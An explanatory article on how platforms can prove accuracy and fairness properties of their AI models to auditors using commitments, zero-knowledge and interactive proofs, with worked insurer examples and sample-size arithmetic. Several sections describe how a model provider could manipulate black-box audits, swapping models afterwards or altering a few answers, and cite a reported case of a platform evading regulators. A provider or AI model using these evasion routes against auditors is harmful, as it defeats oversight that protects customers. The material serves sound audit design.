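# Interactive and zero-knowledge audits: how a platform can prove properties of its AI model to an auditor

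## What does it mean for a platform to prove something about its model?

An audit of an AI model is an outsider's check on whether the model has the properties that the company running it claims. In most audits, the outsider sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs, and the company only has to keep the service running. In interactive and zero-knowledge audits, the company must also commit to a specific model in advance, answer challenges it could not foresee, and supply evidence that would expose it if it lied. Theoretical computer scientists and cryptographers have developed the underlying methods since the 1980s to let a party with few resources (the verifier) check a claim by a powerful party it does not trust (the prover). In an audit, the auditor is the verifier, and the platform (the company that owns or runs the model) is the prover.

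Suppose an insurance company has a model that approves or denies claims. (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also uses an insurer as an example.) The company announces that the model is at least 95% accurate and treats men and women alike. It will not show the model to anyone, because competitors could copy it.

Both statements need precise definitions before anyone can prove them. "95% accurate" can mean that the model gets at most 5% wrong on a given list of claims whose correct outcomes are known. "Alike" is harder to make precise because fairness has several competing definitions. A simple one, demographic parity, compares approval rates. If the model approves 80% of men's claims and 77% of women's, the gap is three percentage points, and the insurer passes if that is within the limit the two sides agreed beforehand.

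### Three ways to check the insurer

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, explains why making a firm disclose its model to an auditor often falls short. The firm may have a legitimate trade secret or hold data that the law forbids it to reveal, and people who know a scoring rule can game it. The source code of a machine-learning system also shows only how the system learns, not the decision rule it learned from the data. An auditor who obtains the trained model can run any test on it, but still can't tell whether the insurer used that same model on a particular customer's claim last week.

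An auditor can avoid the secrecy problem by querying the model from outside. The auditor submits test claims, collects the decisions and counts the errors. Kroll and colleagues rank this black-box testing as the least powerful of the available methods. It is especially weak here because the auditor cannot confirm that the replies come from the model customers face, or even that they all come from the same model.

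The remaining option is to make the insurer prove its answers. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) argue that the insurer should bear this burden because it gains from a favourable result and usually has far more computing power and staff than any one auditor. Producing the evidence takes much more work than checking it, but under some conditions the insurer can do that work once and many auditors can reuse it.

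### What the proof has to guarantee

A proof in a mathematics journal is a fixed text, and a correct one leaves no doubt. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) relaxed both features. In its interactive proofs, the verifier can ask the prover questions, can choose them at random, and may reach the wrong conclusion with very small probability. The prover can have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must finish in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the statement.

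Completeness guarantees that an honest prover with a true claim passes, except with small probability. If the insurer's model meets the agreed standard and the insurer follows the procedure, its certificate, the proof it produces for others to check, will almost always be accepted. Without completeness, honest firms would have little reason to take part.

Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier rejects a false claim, except with small probability, whatever the prover does. The insurer should fail to prove a false claim even if it runs different software from the one prescribed or invents its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier need not trust the prover's program or even know what it is, as long as it can trust that its own coin tosses are random. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority outcome makes both kinds of error as rare as one likes, though never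 impossible. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986), the computer scientist Manuel Blum described the result as "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)" evidence. Many systems in use today offer a slightly weaker guarantee, because they are sound only against a prover that cannot break certain cryptography. Specialists call these "arguments", but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) counts them as proofs, as does most of the literature on AI audits.

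Zero knowledge is a separate guarantee that protects the insurer by ensuring that the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser and colleagues defined it by requiring that the auditor could have generated everything it sees during the exchange quickly and without the insurer, given only that the claim is true. An exchange that the auditor could have produced alone cannot reveal the insurer's secrets. The guarantee must hold even if the auditor breaks the rules to try to extract information.

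An audit can have soundness without zero knowledge. Luck and colleagues note that when the model is public, the parties can save effort by dropping the secrecy. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency business often use the label "zero knowledge" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge.

Another tool, called a commitment, keeps the insurer from changing its model partway through the audit. It is a short digital fingerprint that the insurer computes from the model file and a random number, then hands over or publishes. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and binding, meaning the insurer cannot later find a different model that fits it. A commitment alone doesn't stop the insurer from committing to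 nonsense or later refusing to reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems by letting the insurer prove statements about the committed model without revealing it.

### The four steps of an audit

Protocols throughout the field combine these pieces in roughly the same order. Luck and colleagues call their version commit-sample-prove, and it works as follows for the insurer's accuracy claim.

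1. Commitment. The insurer computes a commitment to its model and sends it to the auditor.
2. Challenge. Only now does the auditor draw the audit set, the inputs on which the insurer must evaluate the model: say 10,000 fresh claims with their correct outcomes.
3. Response. The insurer runs the committed model on all 10,000 claims. It then produces a proof of one combined statement, that it knows a model which fits the commitment and which makes no more than the permitted number of errors on this audit set.
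4. Check. The auditor runs a checking procedure on the commitment, the audit set and the proof, and accepts or rejects. It never sees the model, nor the model's decision on any individual claim.

For the fairness claim, only the statement in the third step changes, to one about the gap between two approval rates. In other designs, the auditor can query the model directly. The platform may then respond with a plain list of results for the whole audit set, and the auditor checks the list by re-evaluating a few of them.

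### Why the platform must not foresee the challenge

The audit works only if the first two steps happen in that order. An insurer that sees the 10,000 claims before it commits to a model can build one that memorises the correct outcomes for those claims and denies nearly all others. Every later step would still succeed, and the proof would be valid.

Unpredictability also lets an auditor catch cheating in a large amount of work by checking a small part of it. Suppose the insurer hands over 10,000 results, 500 of them falsified. The auditor picks 100 entries at random and evaluates those claims again. Each pick has a 5% chance of hitting a falsified entry, so the insurer's chance of escaping detection is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If the insurer had known which 100 entries the auditor would pick, it could have reported those truthfully and escaped every time, even though the auditor checked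 just as many.

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues uses remainders to show the principle without any sampling. Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4 (3 times 3 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2), and 3, 5 and 6 are non-squares. Nobody had a fast way to tell squares from non-squares when the modulus was huge and its factors were unknown. A prover claims that a number *y* is a non-square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends a random square, on tails a random square multiplied by *y*, and it asks the prover which it sent.

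If *y* is a non-square, the products are non-squares, and a powerful prover can always tell the two kinds of message apart. If the claim is false and *y* is a square, both kinds are random squares that look identical, so the prover can only guess. It passes one question with probability 1/2 and *n* questions with probability 1/2 to the power *n*, which is less than one in a million for twenty questions. No amount of computing power improves these odds, because the message does not contain the information the prover needs.

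The same example shows why zero knowledge takes extra work. A dishonest verifier could skip the coin toss, send the number 42, and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square, which it might not have been able to work out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a more elaborate exchange to prevent this leak.

The coins in that example must stay secret, but secrecy is not always necessary. The mathematician László Babai independently devised a version, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which the prover sees each coin toss after it happens. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that anything provable with secret coins can also be proved with public ones. This helps audits because the challenge can come from a public source that all sides can inspect afterwards. Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the audit set from a lottery draw or a random beacon (a service that publishes fresh random numbers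 at regular intervals), as long as the draw happens after the insurer has fixed its model.

The insurer should not supply the randomness alone. Kroll and colleagues warn of operators who rerun a random process until they like the result. A model with a true error rate of 6% will make 50 or fewer errors in about one of every ten random samples of 1,000 claims. An insurer free to redraw the sample could therefore expect to find one that appears to meet the 5% limit after about ten tries.

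### Conversations and certificates

A proof that takes the form of a back-and-forth exchange convinces only the auditor who took part. A saved log would prove little to a customer or a court, because zero knowledge means that the auditor could have fabricated it alone. Non-interactive proofs avoid this problem because the prover can produce them without any input from the verifier. The insurer publishes a single file, which regulators, customers and rivals can each check whenever they choose. Such a proof still relies on random challenges, but the prover typically has to compute them from its own earlier messages with a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose output it cannot steer in practice. The audit set still has to come from outside, after the commitment.

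### Proof and estimate

The proof in the third step establishes a fact about 10,000 particular claims, but the insurer's customers care about the claims they will file next year. Generalizing from those 10,000 claims to future ones takes statistics, as in an opinion poll, and cryptography cannot make that inference exact.

In an example from Luck and colleagues, the insurer passes if its model errs on at most 7% of 10,000 randomly drawn claims. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. Between 5% and 9%, the audit gives no such guarantee. The width of this range, here four percentage points, is called the tolerance gap. With 40,000 claims and a pass mark of 6%, the gap shrinks to two points, so halving the gap takes four times as much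 data.

An audit with 10,000 claims and a pass mark of 7% supports only the statement that the insurer's model is at least 91% accurate, not the advertised 95%. To support 95% at the same confidence, the auditor would have to lower the pass mark to 3%, and the insurer could count on passing only if its model were 99% accurate. A valid certificate for "95% on the audit set" is easy to mistake for a guarantee that the model itself is at least 95% accurate. Couteau and colleagues observe that research on verifiable machine learning has concentrated on proving the computations in an evaluation, with much less work on statistical guarantees about the model.

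### From number theory to automated decisions

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff first presented their definitions in 1985, and their own zero-knowledge proofs concerned squares and non-squares. Soon after, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains, roughly, the statements that a computer can check quickly once it has the right evidence. The insurer's claim is of this type, because anyone holding the model could check the commitment and count the errors. A proof that hides the model must therefore exist in principle. Researchers took up the question of whether the insurer could produce it with a practical amount of computation in later decades.

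Kroll and colleagues brought these tools to lawyers and policymakers in 2017. They proposed that an agency or firm publish a commitment to its decision rule before using it. For each case, it would also publish commitments to the inputs and the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule gives that outcome for those inputs. The public could then confirm that everyone faced the same rule without learning the rule itself, and a court could later order the commitments opened. Their worked example was the US diversity visa lottery. The scheme secures what they called procedural regularity, and they were clear that a rule can be regular and still be bad policy.

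The legal scholar Pauline Kim stressed that last point in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017). She argued that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. In the insurer's case, for example, the "correct" outcomes in the audit set may be past decisions that were themselves unfair. A flawless proof of accuracy would then show only that the model agrees with unfair decisions.

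Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a group of 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, urged developers in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* to move from ethical principles to verifiable claims. They defined these as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely, which is a looser standard than proof. Their ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware. One concerned independent auditors, who could receive privileged access to private information. They also saw a role for encrypted computation, which runs a model while its contents stay encrypted, as a safer way to share sensitive models with auditors. They cautioned that verification would not be enough by itself, because some important claims cannot be verified and developers' incentives would still need outside oversight.

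## Why is it not enough for an auditor to send queries?

Many auditors can't pay for the number of queries that a precise statistical estimate of a model's properties requires. Even a precise estimate describes only the answers the auditor received, and the platform may strategically give customers different ones, during the audit or after it.

### The price of precision

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the insurer's error rate, *p*. It draws *n* claims at random, obtains the model's decision on each, and takes the share of wrong decisions as its estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that this estimate is off by *t* or more:

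Pr( |estimate − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The inequality requires independent draws but assumes nothing about *p*. If the auditor accepts a chance δ of missing by that much, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *n*:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Now let the insurer claim an error rate of 5%, and let the auditor want to catch it if the true rate is 10%. The tolerance gap *g* is 0.05. With a pass mark halfway between, at 7.5%, the estimate must be accurate to within *t* = *g*/2 = 0.025. For a 1% chance of error, ln(2/0.01) is about 5.30 and 2t² is 0.00125, so the auditor needs about 4,240 evaluations. (A true claim fails only if the estimate is too high, and a false one passes only if it is too low. The one-sided form of the inequality therefore allows about 3,685.)

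In terms of the gap g, the formula is n = 2 ln(2/δ)/g². Extra confidence raises n much less than extra precision does. With a five-point gap, cutting the chance of error from 1% to one in a million raises n to about 11,600. With a 1% chance of error, narrowing the gap from five points to one multiplies n by 25, to about 106,000.

Comparing two groups requires a larger sample than estimating one rate, because both rates carry sampling error. The same inequality, applied to the difference between two approval rates, gives a sample of about 8,480 people from each group, or 17,000 in all, for the same five-point gap. If one group makes up a tenth of claimants, the auditor has to go through about 85,000 random claims to find enough of its members.

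These numbers matter most when a person has to judge each output, which Couteau and colleagues note is common in evaluations of harmfulness or usefulness. At five minutes per judgement, 4,240 evaluations take about 350 hours.

Yan and Zhang (2022) showed in *Active Fairness Auditing* that an auditor can use fewer queries on simple models by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Suppose the auditor knows that the insurer uses a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the applicant's attributes with a cut-off, and also knows the normal distribution that the attributes follow in each group. The number of queries then grows roughly with the number of attributes, and only slowly with the precision required.

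For flexible models, the reduction in queries can disappear. Yan and Zhang measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of a given type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. When this number is much larger than 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, for some populations and models every strategy needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, which is already enough for random sampling.

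### Answers that customers never get

Kroll and colleagues noted that in black-box testing the auditor cannot confirm which model produced the replies, and sending more queries does not fix this. The platform may treat the audit's queries differently from ordinary ones, or it may pass the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. The auditor often cannot surprise the platform either, because regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

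Researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them, and critics of a study of polarisation on Facebook found that the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Neither episode proves an intent to deceive, since algorithms also change for commercial reasons. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a third case that is harder to explain that way. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, and repeatedly ran the same searches to delete the results before the regulators saw them.

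A platform can mislead an auditor by altering only a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, changing two answers hides a one-percentage-point difference in approval rates.

### What the recorded answers rule out

Yan and Zhang studied the other possibility, that the company changes its model after the audit. They assume that the company's answers during the audit are genuine and that it can't change them afterwards, since the auditor can always repeat an old query. On every other input, the company may switch to a different model from a class the auditor knows, such as linear rules. They also assume that the auditor knows the population well enough to compute any given model's disparity (the demographic parity gap) exactly.

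Under their definition, an estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the class that reproduces the recorded answers has a disparity within ε of the estimate. The auditor then doesn't need to know which of those models the company runs later.

Random sampling does not guarantee this. Suppose a group has 800 people, the model is flexible enough to give them any pattern of decisions, and everyone in the comparison group receives the same decision. An auditor who queries 400 of the 800 at random gets a good estimate of the approval rate but learns nothing about the other 400, so the company can later change their decisions and move the rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang also give an example in which an ordinary estimate takes a fixed number of queries however large the group is, while a manipulation-proof estimate takes a number proportional to the group's size.

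Choosing queries carefully helps when the class of possible models is more restricted. At each step, the best deterministic strategy picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, and it stops once all the models consistent with the answers have nearly the same disparity. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate how many queries this strategy will take. Yan and Zhang therefore also designed a practical method, which searches for two models that give the same answers to the queries so far but differ as much as possible in disparity, then adds queries to distinguish them.

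They tested it with logistic regression, a linear method, on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and on a smaller dataset of students' exam performance. With 20 to 120 queries, their method always left a narrower range of possible disparities than random sampling or a standard active-learning algorithm did. However, linear models are the favourable case for the method, and it has to train new models repeatedly, which becomes impractical when the models are large.

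### Why flexible models defeat clever querying

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same rules and examines what happens as the models become more flexible. The platform declares its class of models, answers honestly during the audit, and may then switch to any model in the class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The set of possible inputs is finite, the decisions are yes or no, and both the platform and the auditor know which group each person belongs to.

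In the extreme case the class contains every possible assignment of decisions to people. If the auditor has queried a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of the other, the range of disparities that remain possible has width

2 − (a + b)

Disparity runs from −1 to +1, so if the range of values still possible after an audit has a width of 2, the audit has ruled out nothing. Querying 10% of each group narrows the width to 1.8. To narrow it to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

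The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or what the answers were. Any strategy therefore does exactly as well as a random sample with the same shares of the two groups. This is because the answer for one person carries no information about anyone else when every pattern of decisions is possible. An auditor who doesn't know the platform's class of models is in the same position, because they have to allow for every pattern.

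Real models cannot produce every pattern over a whole population. Godinot and colleagues therefore extend the argument to models that can fit any labels on a set the size of the audit while staying accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. They again conclude that no strategy beats random sampling. The support for this conclusion is weaker than in the first version, because the extended argument gives only a lower bound on the width of the remaining range instead of its exact width.

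Their experiments covered linear models, perceptrons (small neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, with about 500 settings. They used the COMPAS and student datasets, as Yan and Zhang had, and a larger dataset on income. Each audit queried 10% of the records. The remaining range grew with the models' capacity, measured by how well they could fit random labels. It came close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data but stayed well below 2 on COMPAS.

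On the two larger datasets, the settings with the best accuracy on new data were also easy to audit, which helps an auditor if the platform is honest. A dishonest platform could choose the settings that are hardest to audit, and in most cases this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues infer that a platform with large models can always manipulate an audit of this kind without losing much accuracy.

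The range measures only what an audit fails to exclude, and a company may have no use for the models at its far ends. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated in *Fairness Auditing* that, after an audit of *B* people, a company can raise the disparity by at least (N − B)/s, where *s* is the size of the larger group and *N* is the number of decisions whose reversal would raise the disparity.

Suppose the insurer approves 80% of 5,000 men and 77% of 5,000 women. Reversing the decisions on the 1,000 rejected men and the 3,850 approved women would widen the gap, so *N* is 4,850. Even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 of these cases to audit, the gap can still grow by 77 percentage points, from 3 to 80. An insurer that did this would reject most women regardless of their claims, and would probably lose customers and money. The bound also assumes that the company can deploy any classifier.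 When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression on COMPAS, auditing about 50 records left it very little room to change the gap.

### Attempts to strengthen the auditor

In one remedy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a set of cases with known correct outcomes and let it flag the platform if too many answers disagree with them. This fails completely if the platform knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the platform can then choose answers that look both plausible and fair. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection against a strategic platform.

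Private data helps the auditor more on some tasks than on others. In simulated audits on US employment records and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount the platform could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted, recognising smiles. On harder tasks, even models whose answers have not been altered make many mistakes, so the auditor cannot tell altered answers from ordinary errors.

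In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) determined how many queries an audit needs if it aims to learn only the disparity and not the model, a question Yan and Zhang had left open. Their method compares members of different groups directly, and one version tolerates falsified answers if the platform corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half. But a platform that controls every answer can exceed that limit.

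Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead hide which inputs the auditor checks. The platform labels a large set of inputs and cannot change the labels afterwards. The auditor then reads some of the labels through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the platform from seeing which ones. The auditor already knows the outputs for a few of the inputs, and a wrong label on any of these exposes the platform. Godinot and colleagues calculated that the chance of catching a manipulation was often about twice as high as in an open audit. The chance stayed very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of the records, even with 50 known outputs. The calculation also depends on how many altered labels would be enough to pass the audit reliably, and a platform might pass with fewer.

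Regulators could also demand documents. *Adversarial Multiplicity*, a paper from November 2026, assumes that developers avoid outright lies in their documentation because the penalties would be severe. Under that assumption, it finds that an auditor can detect hand-edited model parameters with the training data and code together, but not with queries alone. The data and code do not reveal whether a developer trained many models and presented the most convenient one, since retraining with them would reproduce that model. Detecting this would also require pre-registration, in which the developer records its plans in advance.

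### What an active platform could add

A platform that takes part in the audit can do the evaluations that the auditor lacks the resources to do. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor and the platform together must do at least on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but the platform can do most of them while the auditor checks on the order of 1/g. Their guarantees apply only if the owner fixes the model before the audit.

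The platform can also commit to one fixed model and tie its answers to it. In the theory of manipulation-proof audits, auditing is hard because many models agree with the recorded answers. A commitment leaves the platform only one of them, so an ordinary estimate is enough, however flexible the model is. For a five-point gap in an error rate, that estimate takes about 4,240 evaluations. Without a commitment, an auditor facing a fully flexible model would have to query nearly the whole population. This holds only if the auditor draws its sample after the commitment, and it protects customers only if the platform can show that their decisions also come from the committed model.

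## How much of the auditor's work can an interactive proof take over?

An unaided auditor needs about 4,240 evaluations to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. With the platform's help, the auditor needs only about 182, although the platform must do about 17,000. The method is an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier looks at only a small part of the object being checked. Because it skips the rest, the verifier can't detect tiny falsehoods and is guaranteed to reject only claims that are far from true. In an audit, the tolerance gap *g* determines how far from true a claim must be for this guarantee to apply.

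Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced such proofs in 2004, and Couteau and colleagues adapted them to model audits. They use "evaluation" to mean running the model on one case and scoring the result, which may take a quick calculation or a human expert. They count the effort of an evaluation separately from the effort of obtaining the case.

### Turning audit claims into averages

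The proofs cover one type of claim, that a yes-or-no rule holds in a stated share of cases. Such a share is an average in which each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. The insurer's error rate is the share of cases for which "the decision was wrong" is true. Many other audit criteria reduce to a few shares and some arithmetic:

| Criterion | Shares to prove | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | wrong decisions |
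| Harmlessness | 1 | outputs that a judge rates as harmful |
| Average-case robustness | 1 | cases where a small change to the input changes the decision |
| Calibration at one score | 2 | cases with that score, and those among them with a positive outcome |
| Demographic parity | 4 | members of each group, and approved members of each group |
| Equal opportunity | 4 | the same, counting only people who deserve approval |
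| Equalized odds | 8 | the same, for people who deserve approval and for people who don't |

The method also works for an average of ratings between 0 and 1. The auditor draws a random threshold for each case and checks whether the rating reaches it, which happens with a probability equal to the rating. The method doesn't work for worst-case claims, because a low average failure rate under small changes to the input doesn't rule out a particular change that always makes the model fail.

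For demographic parity, suppose half the insurer's customers are men and half are women, and the model approves 80% of the men and 77% of the women. Approved men then make up 40% of all customers, and approved women 38.5%. Dividing each of these shares by that group's 50% share of customers recovers the two approval rates. Each of the four shares has some error, so the auditor has to allow some slack when comparing the rates.

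The parties also have to agree on how to measure unfairness. Approval rates of 80% and 77% differ by three points, and so do rates of 4% and 1%, but in the second case one group is approved four times as often as the other. Couteau and colleagues leave the choice between differences and ratios open because it depends on what one thinks fairness requires.

Approval rates for rare groups take more work to prove because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If women file only 10% of the cases, an error of half a point in the share of all cases that are filed by women and approved becomes an error of five points in women's approval rate. To keep a five-point gap for the rate, the insurer has to prove the share with a gap of about half a point, which takes ten times as many evaluations by the auditor and a hundred times as many by the insurer. When the records show who filed each case,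 the auditor can discard the men's cases before anyone evaluates them. It then has to collect ten times as many cases, but nobody has to evaluate more. If a source can supply women's cases on request, the auditor doesn't have to collect the extra cases either.

### The spot-check protocol

Take the earlier example of a claimed 5% error rate and a five-point gap (*g* = 0.05). The insurer fixes its model beforehand.

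1. The auditor draws *m* random cases and sends them to the insurer.
2. The insurer evaluates all of them and returns a list that marks each decision as right or wrong.
3. The auditor rejects if the list shows an error rate more than *g*/4 above the claimed one, which here means above 6.25%.
4. The auditor picks *k* entries at random, evaluates those cases itself, and rejects if any entry is false.

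The sample has to be large enough that its error rate is within *g*/4 of the model's, except with a small probability δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

m = 8 · ln(2/δ) / g²

cases, or 16,955 for a δ of 1%.

If an insurer is honest and its claim is true, the spot checks always agree with its list, and the list shows at most 6.25% errors unless the sample is unrepresentative. The insurer therefore fails the audit with a probability of at most 1%.

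Now suppose the true error rate is above 10%. Unless the sample is unrepresentative, the model gets more than 8.75% of the cases wrong. A list that passes step 3 shows at most 6.25%, so more than 2.5% of its entries are false, at least 424 of them. Each spot check has at least a 2.5% chance of hitting one. The probability that *k* checks all miss is at most

(1 − g/2)^k

which falls below 1% at *k* = 182. Adding the 1% chance of an unrepresentative sample, a false claim passes with a probability of at most 2%. This holds however much computing power the insurer has.

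At five minutes per judgement, the auditor's work falls from about 350 hours to 15, while the insurer works about 1,400. The total effort is four times that of an unaided audit. An unaided auditor can allow a sampling error as large as the distance to the pass mark, *g*/2, but here the parties have to reserve part of the gap so that any successful lie is large enough for a few checks to find. If they instead allow a sampling error of *g*/3, the insurer needs about 9,540 evaluations and the auditor about 275. Couteau and colleagues use a more lenient pass mark in their own protocol, *g*/2 above the claimed rate, with which the auditor would need 367 spot checks.

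An interactive proof helps the auditor more when the audit must be more precise. For a one-point gap, an auditor working alone needs about 106,000 evaluations. With the insurer's help, the auditor needs only 919, but the insurer does about 424,000.

All of this depends on the auditor getting true results when it re-evaluates a case. Couteau and colleagues assume that both sides can query the same fixed model. But if the model runs only on the insurer's servers, the insurer could answer the 182 queries with the same false decisions it put in its list. The auditor would still catch false scoring, such as a harmful output marked as harmless, but would miss false outputs. To rule those out, the auditor needs either a copy of the model that it controls or a proof that the committed model produced each output.

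### Proving a total without sending the list

*Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) used a check based on binary splitting, which replaces the list with a single total. Suppose the insurer reports 1,000 errors in a sample of 16,000 cases when there are really 1,400. The auditor secretly picks one case at random. The insurer splits the sample in half and states the number of errors in each half, and the two numbers must add up to 1,000. The auditor then reveals which half contains its case, and the insurer splits that half in the same way. After 14 splits only the chosen case remains, and the insurer's last number marks it as right or wrong. The auditor evaluates the case and compares its result with the insurer's.

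The insurer has to hide 400 errors, or 2.5% of the sample. It could report one half truthfully and hide all 400 in the other. The auditor's randomly chosen case then has a one-in-two chance of being in the half with the hidden errors, where they make up 5% of the cases. However the insurer distributes the errors, their expected share of the part containing the auditor's case stays at 2.5% through every division. At the last step, only that case remains, and the insurer has either misreported it or not, so the auditor catches the lie with a probability of at least 2.5%. This matches the probability for one spot check on a list, and 182 repetitions again bring the chance of missing the lie below 1%.

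With a five-point gap, the method saves no communication, because the subtotals for 182 repetitions take about 19,500 bits and a list of 16,955 yes-or-no verdicts takes 16,955. With a one-point gap, the subtotals take about 160,000 bits and the list about 424,000, but even that list is only 53 kilobytes. Couteau and colleagues themselves call the saving modest. Their protocol checks the total with a different recursive method that takes fewer rounds, developed by Noga Amir, Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum. Amir and colleagues had needed on the order of 1/g³ evaluations from the platform. Sampling once at the start and reusing the results reduces this to 1/g².

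### Why neither side can do much less

For claims well away from 0% and 100%, no protocol can improve on these orders of magnitude, 1/*g* evaluations for the auditor and 1/*g*² for the platform. If a model meets its claim and its results are then changed on a randomly chosen share of cases slightly larger than *g*, the claim becomes false, but a cheating platform can send exactly the messages it would have sent before. The auditor notices only if it evaluates one of the changed cases, and with far fewer than 1/*g* evaluations it probably won't.

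The platform's share has a different explanation, which is a limit on the combined work. The platform and the auditor together cannot use far fewer than 1/g² evaluations. If they could, an auditor working alone could do the honest platform's evaluations as well as its own and finish the audit with equally few, which the statistics of sampling rule out.

Couteau and colleagues also prove that the small risk of failing an honest platform is unavoidable. To guarantee that an honest platform with a true claim always passes, the two sides would together have to evaluate a fixed fraction of all possible cases.

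### Real cases and generated ones

The auditor must collect the real cases itself, because the platform could select easy ones. It needs on the order of 1/*g*² cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction reduces this. If the model's error rates on two populations differ by about 2*g*, a cheating platform that faces the worse population can invent cases from the better one and behave as an honest platform would there. The auditor's own sample is then its only evidence of which population it is dealing with, and distinguishing two rates that close takes on the order of 1/*g*² draws.

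In the example, accepting help raises the number of real cases the auditor must collect from 4,240 to 16,955. The protocol is worth using when cases are plentiful and evaluating them takes a lot of work, as with chat logs that an expert has to read. If cases are hard to obtain, the auditor may do better without help.

Claims of no errors at all are an exception. If the insurer says its model never approves a payment to a fictitious person, the auditor can run 90 random tests by itself. If none fails, it can rule out a failure rate above 5% with 99% confidence.

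The auditor doesn't need to collect cases if it uses a generator, a public program that turns random numbers into artificial cases. The auditor sends the insurer a short seed that determines the whole audit set. The insurer generates and evaluates every case, while the auditor generates only the ones it checks, on the order of 1/g. Proving a total is more useful here because the auditor no longer sends the cases, so the insurer's list would be by far the longest message. The resulting certificate applies to the generated cases, which may differ from real ones.

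### One audit set for many auditors

With a generator, the insurer can also run its evaluations once for everybody. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the evaluation rules and a recipe for turning a public random value into an audit set. They then wait for a value that nobody controls, such as the result of a named lottery draw. Couteau and colleagues interpret "nobody controls" in economic terms, reasoning that anyone who could rig a lottery would have a more direct way to profit from it than passing an audit.

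Testing several criteria on the same set adds little to the cost. For *k* criteria, the number of cases is

m = 8 · ln(2k/δ) / g²

which gives about 24,300 for ten criteria and 31,700 for a hundred, compared with 16,955 for one. The insurer can reuse the model's outputs for all of them. If a criterion depends on human judgement, though, it still has to pay for a new judgement of every output. Each auditor then needs about 182 evaluations per claim, so twenty auditors checking one claim do 3,640 evaluations between them. Working separately without help, they would do about 85,000.

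The lottery chooses only the cases, so each auditor still has to draw its own spot checks and keep them secret until the insurer has committed to its answers.

If all twenty auditors share one audit set, there is a 1% chance that the set is unrepresentative and misleads all of them at once. The chance that at least one auditor's spot checks miss a lie also grows with the number of auditors. To keep that chance below 1% across all twenty, each auditor has to cut its own chance to 0.05%, which takes about 300 checks instead of 182.

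This arrangement doesn't suit real cases. One auditor could collect a sample and publish it for the others, but they would all have to trust that auditor.

### When the judges disagree

The calculations so far assume that both sides would score the same output in the same way. Human judges often don't, particularly on questions of safety, ethics or cultural appropriateness. Couteau and colleagues allow the platform's judges and the auditor's to disagree completely on a share ρ of the cases and by at most γ on the rest, with scores running from 0 to 1. The mean mismatch is then at most

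κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

For yes-or-no judgements that differ in 1% of cases, κ is 1%.

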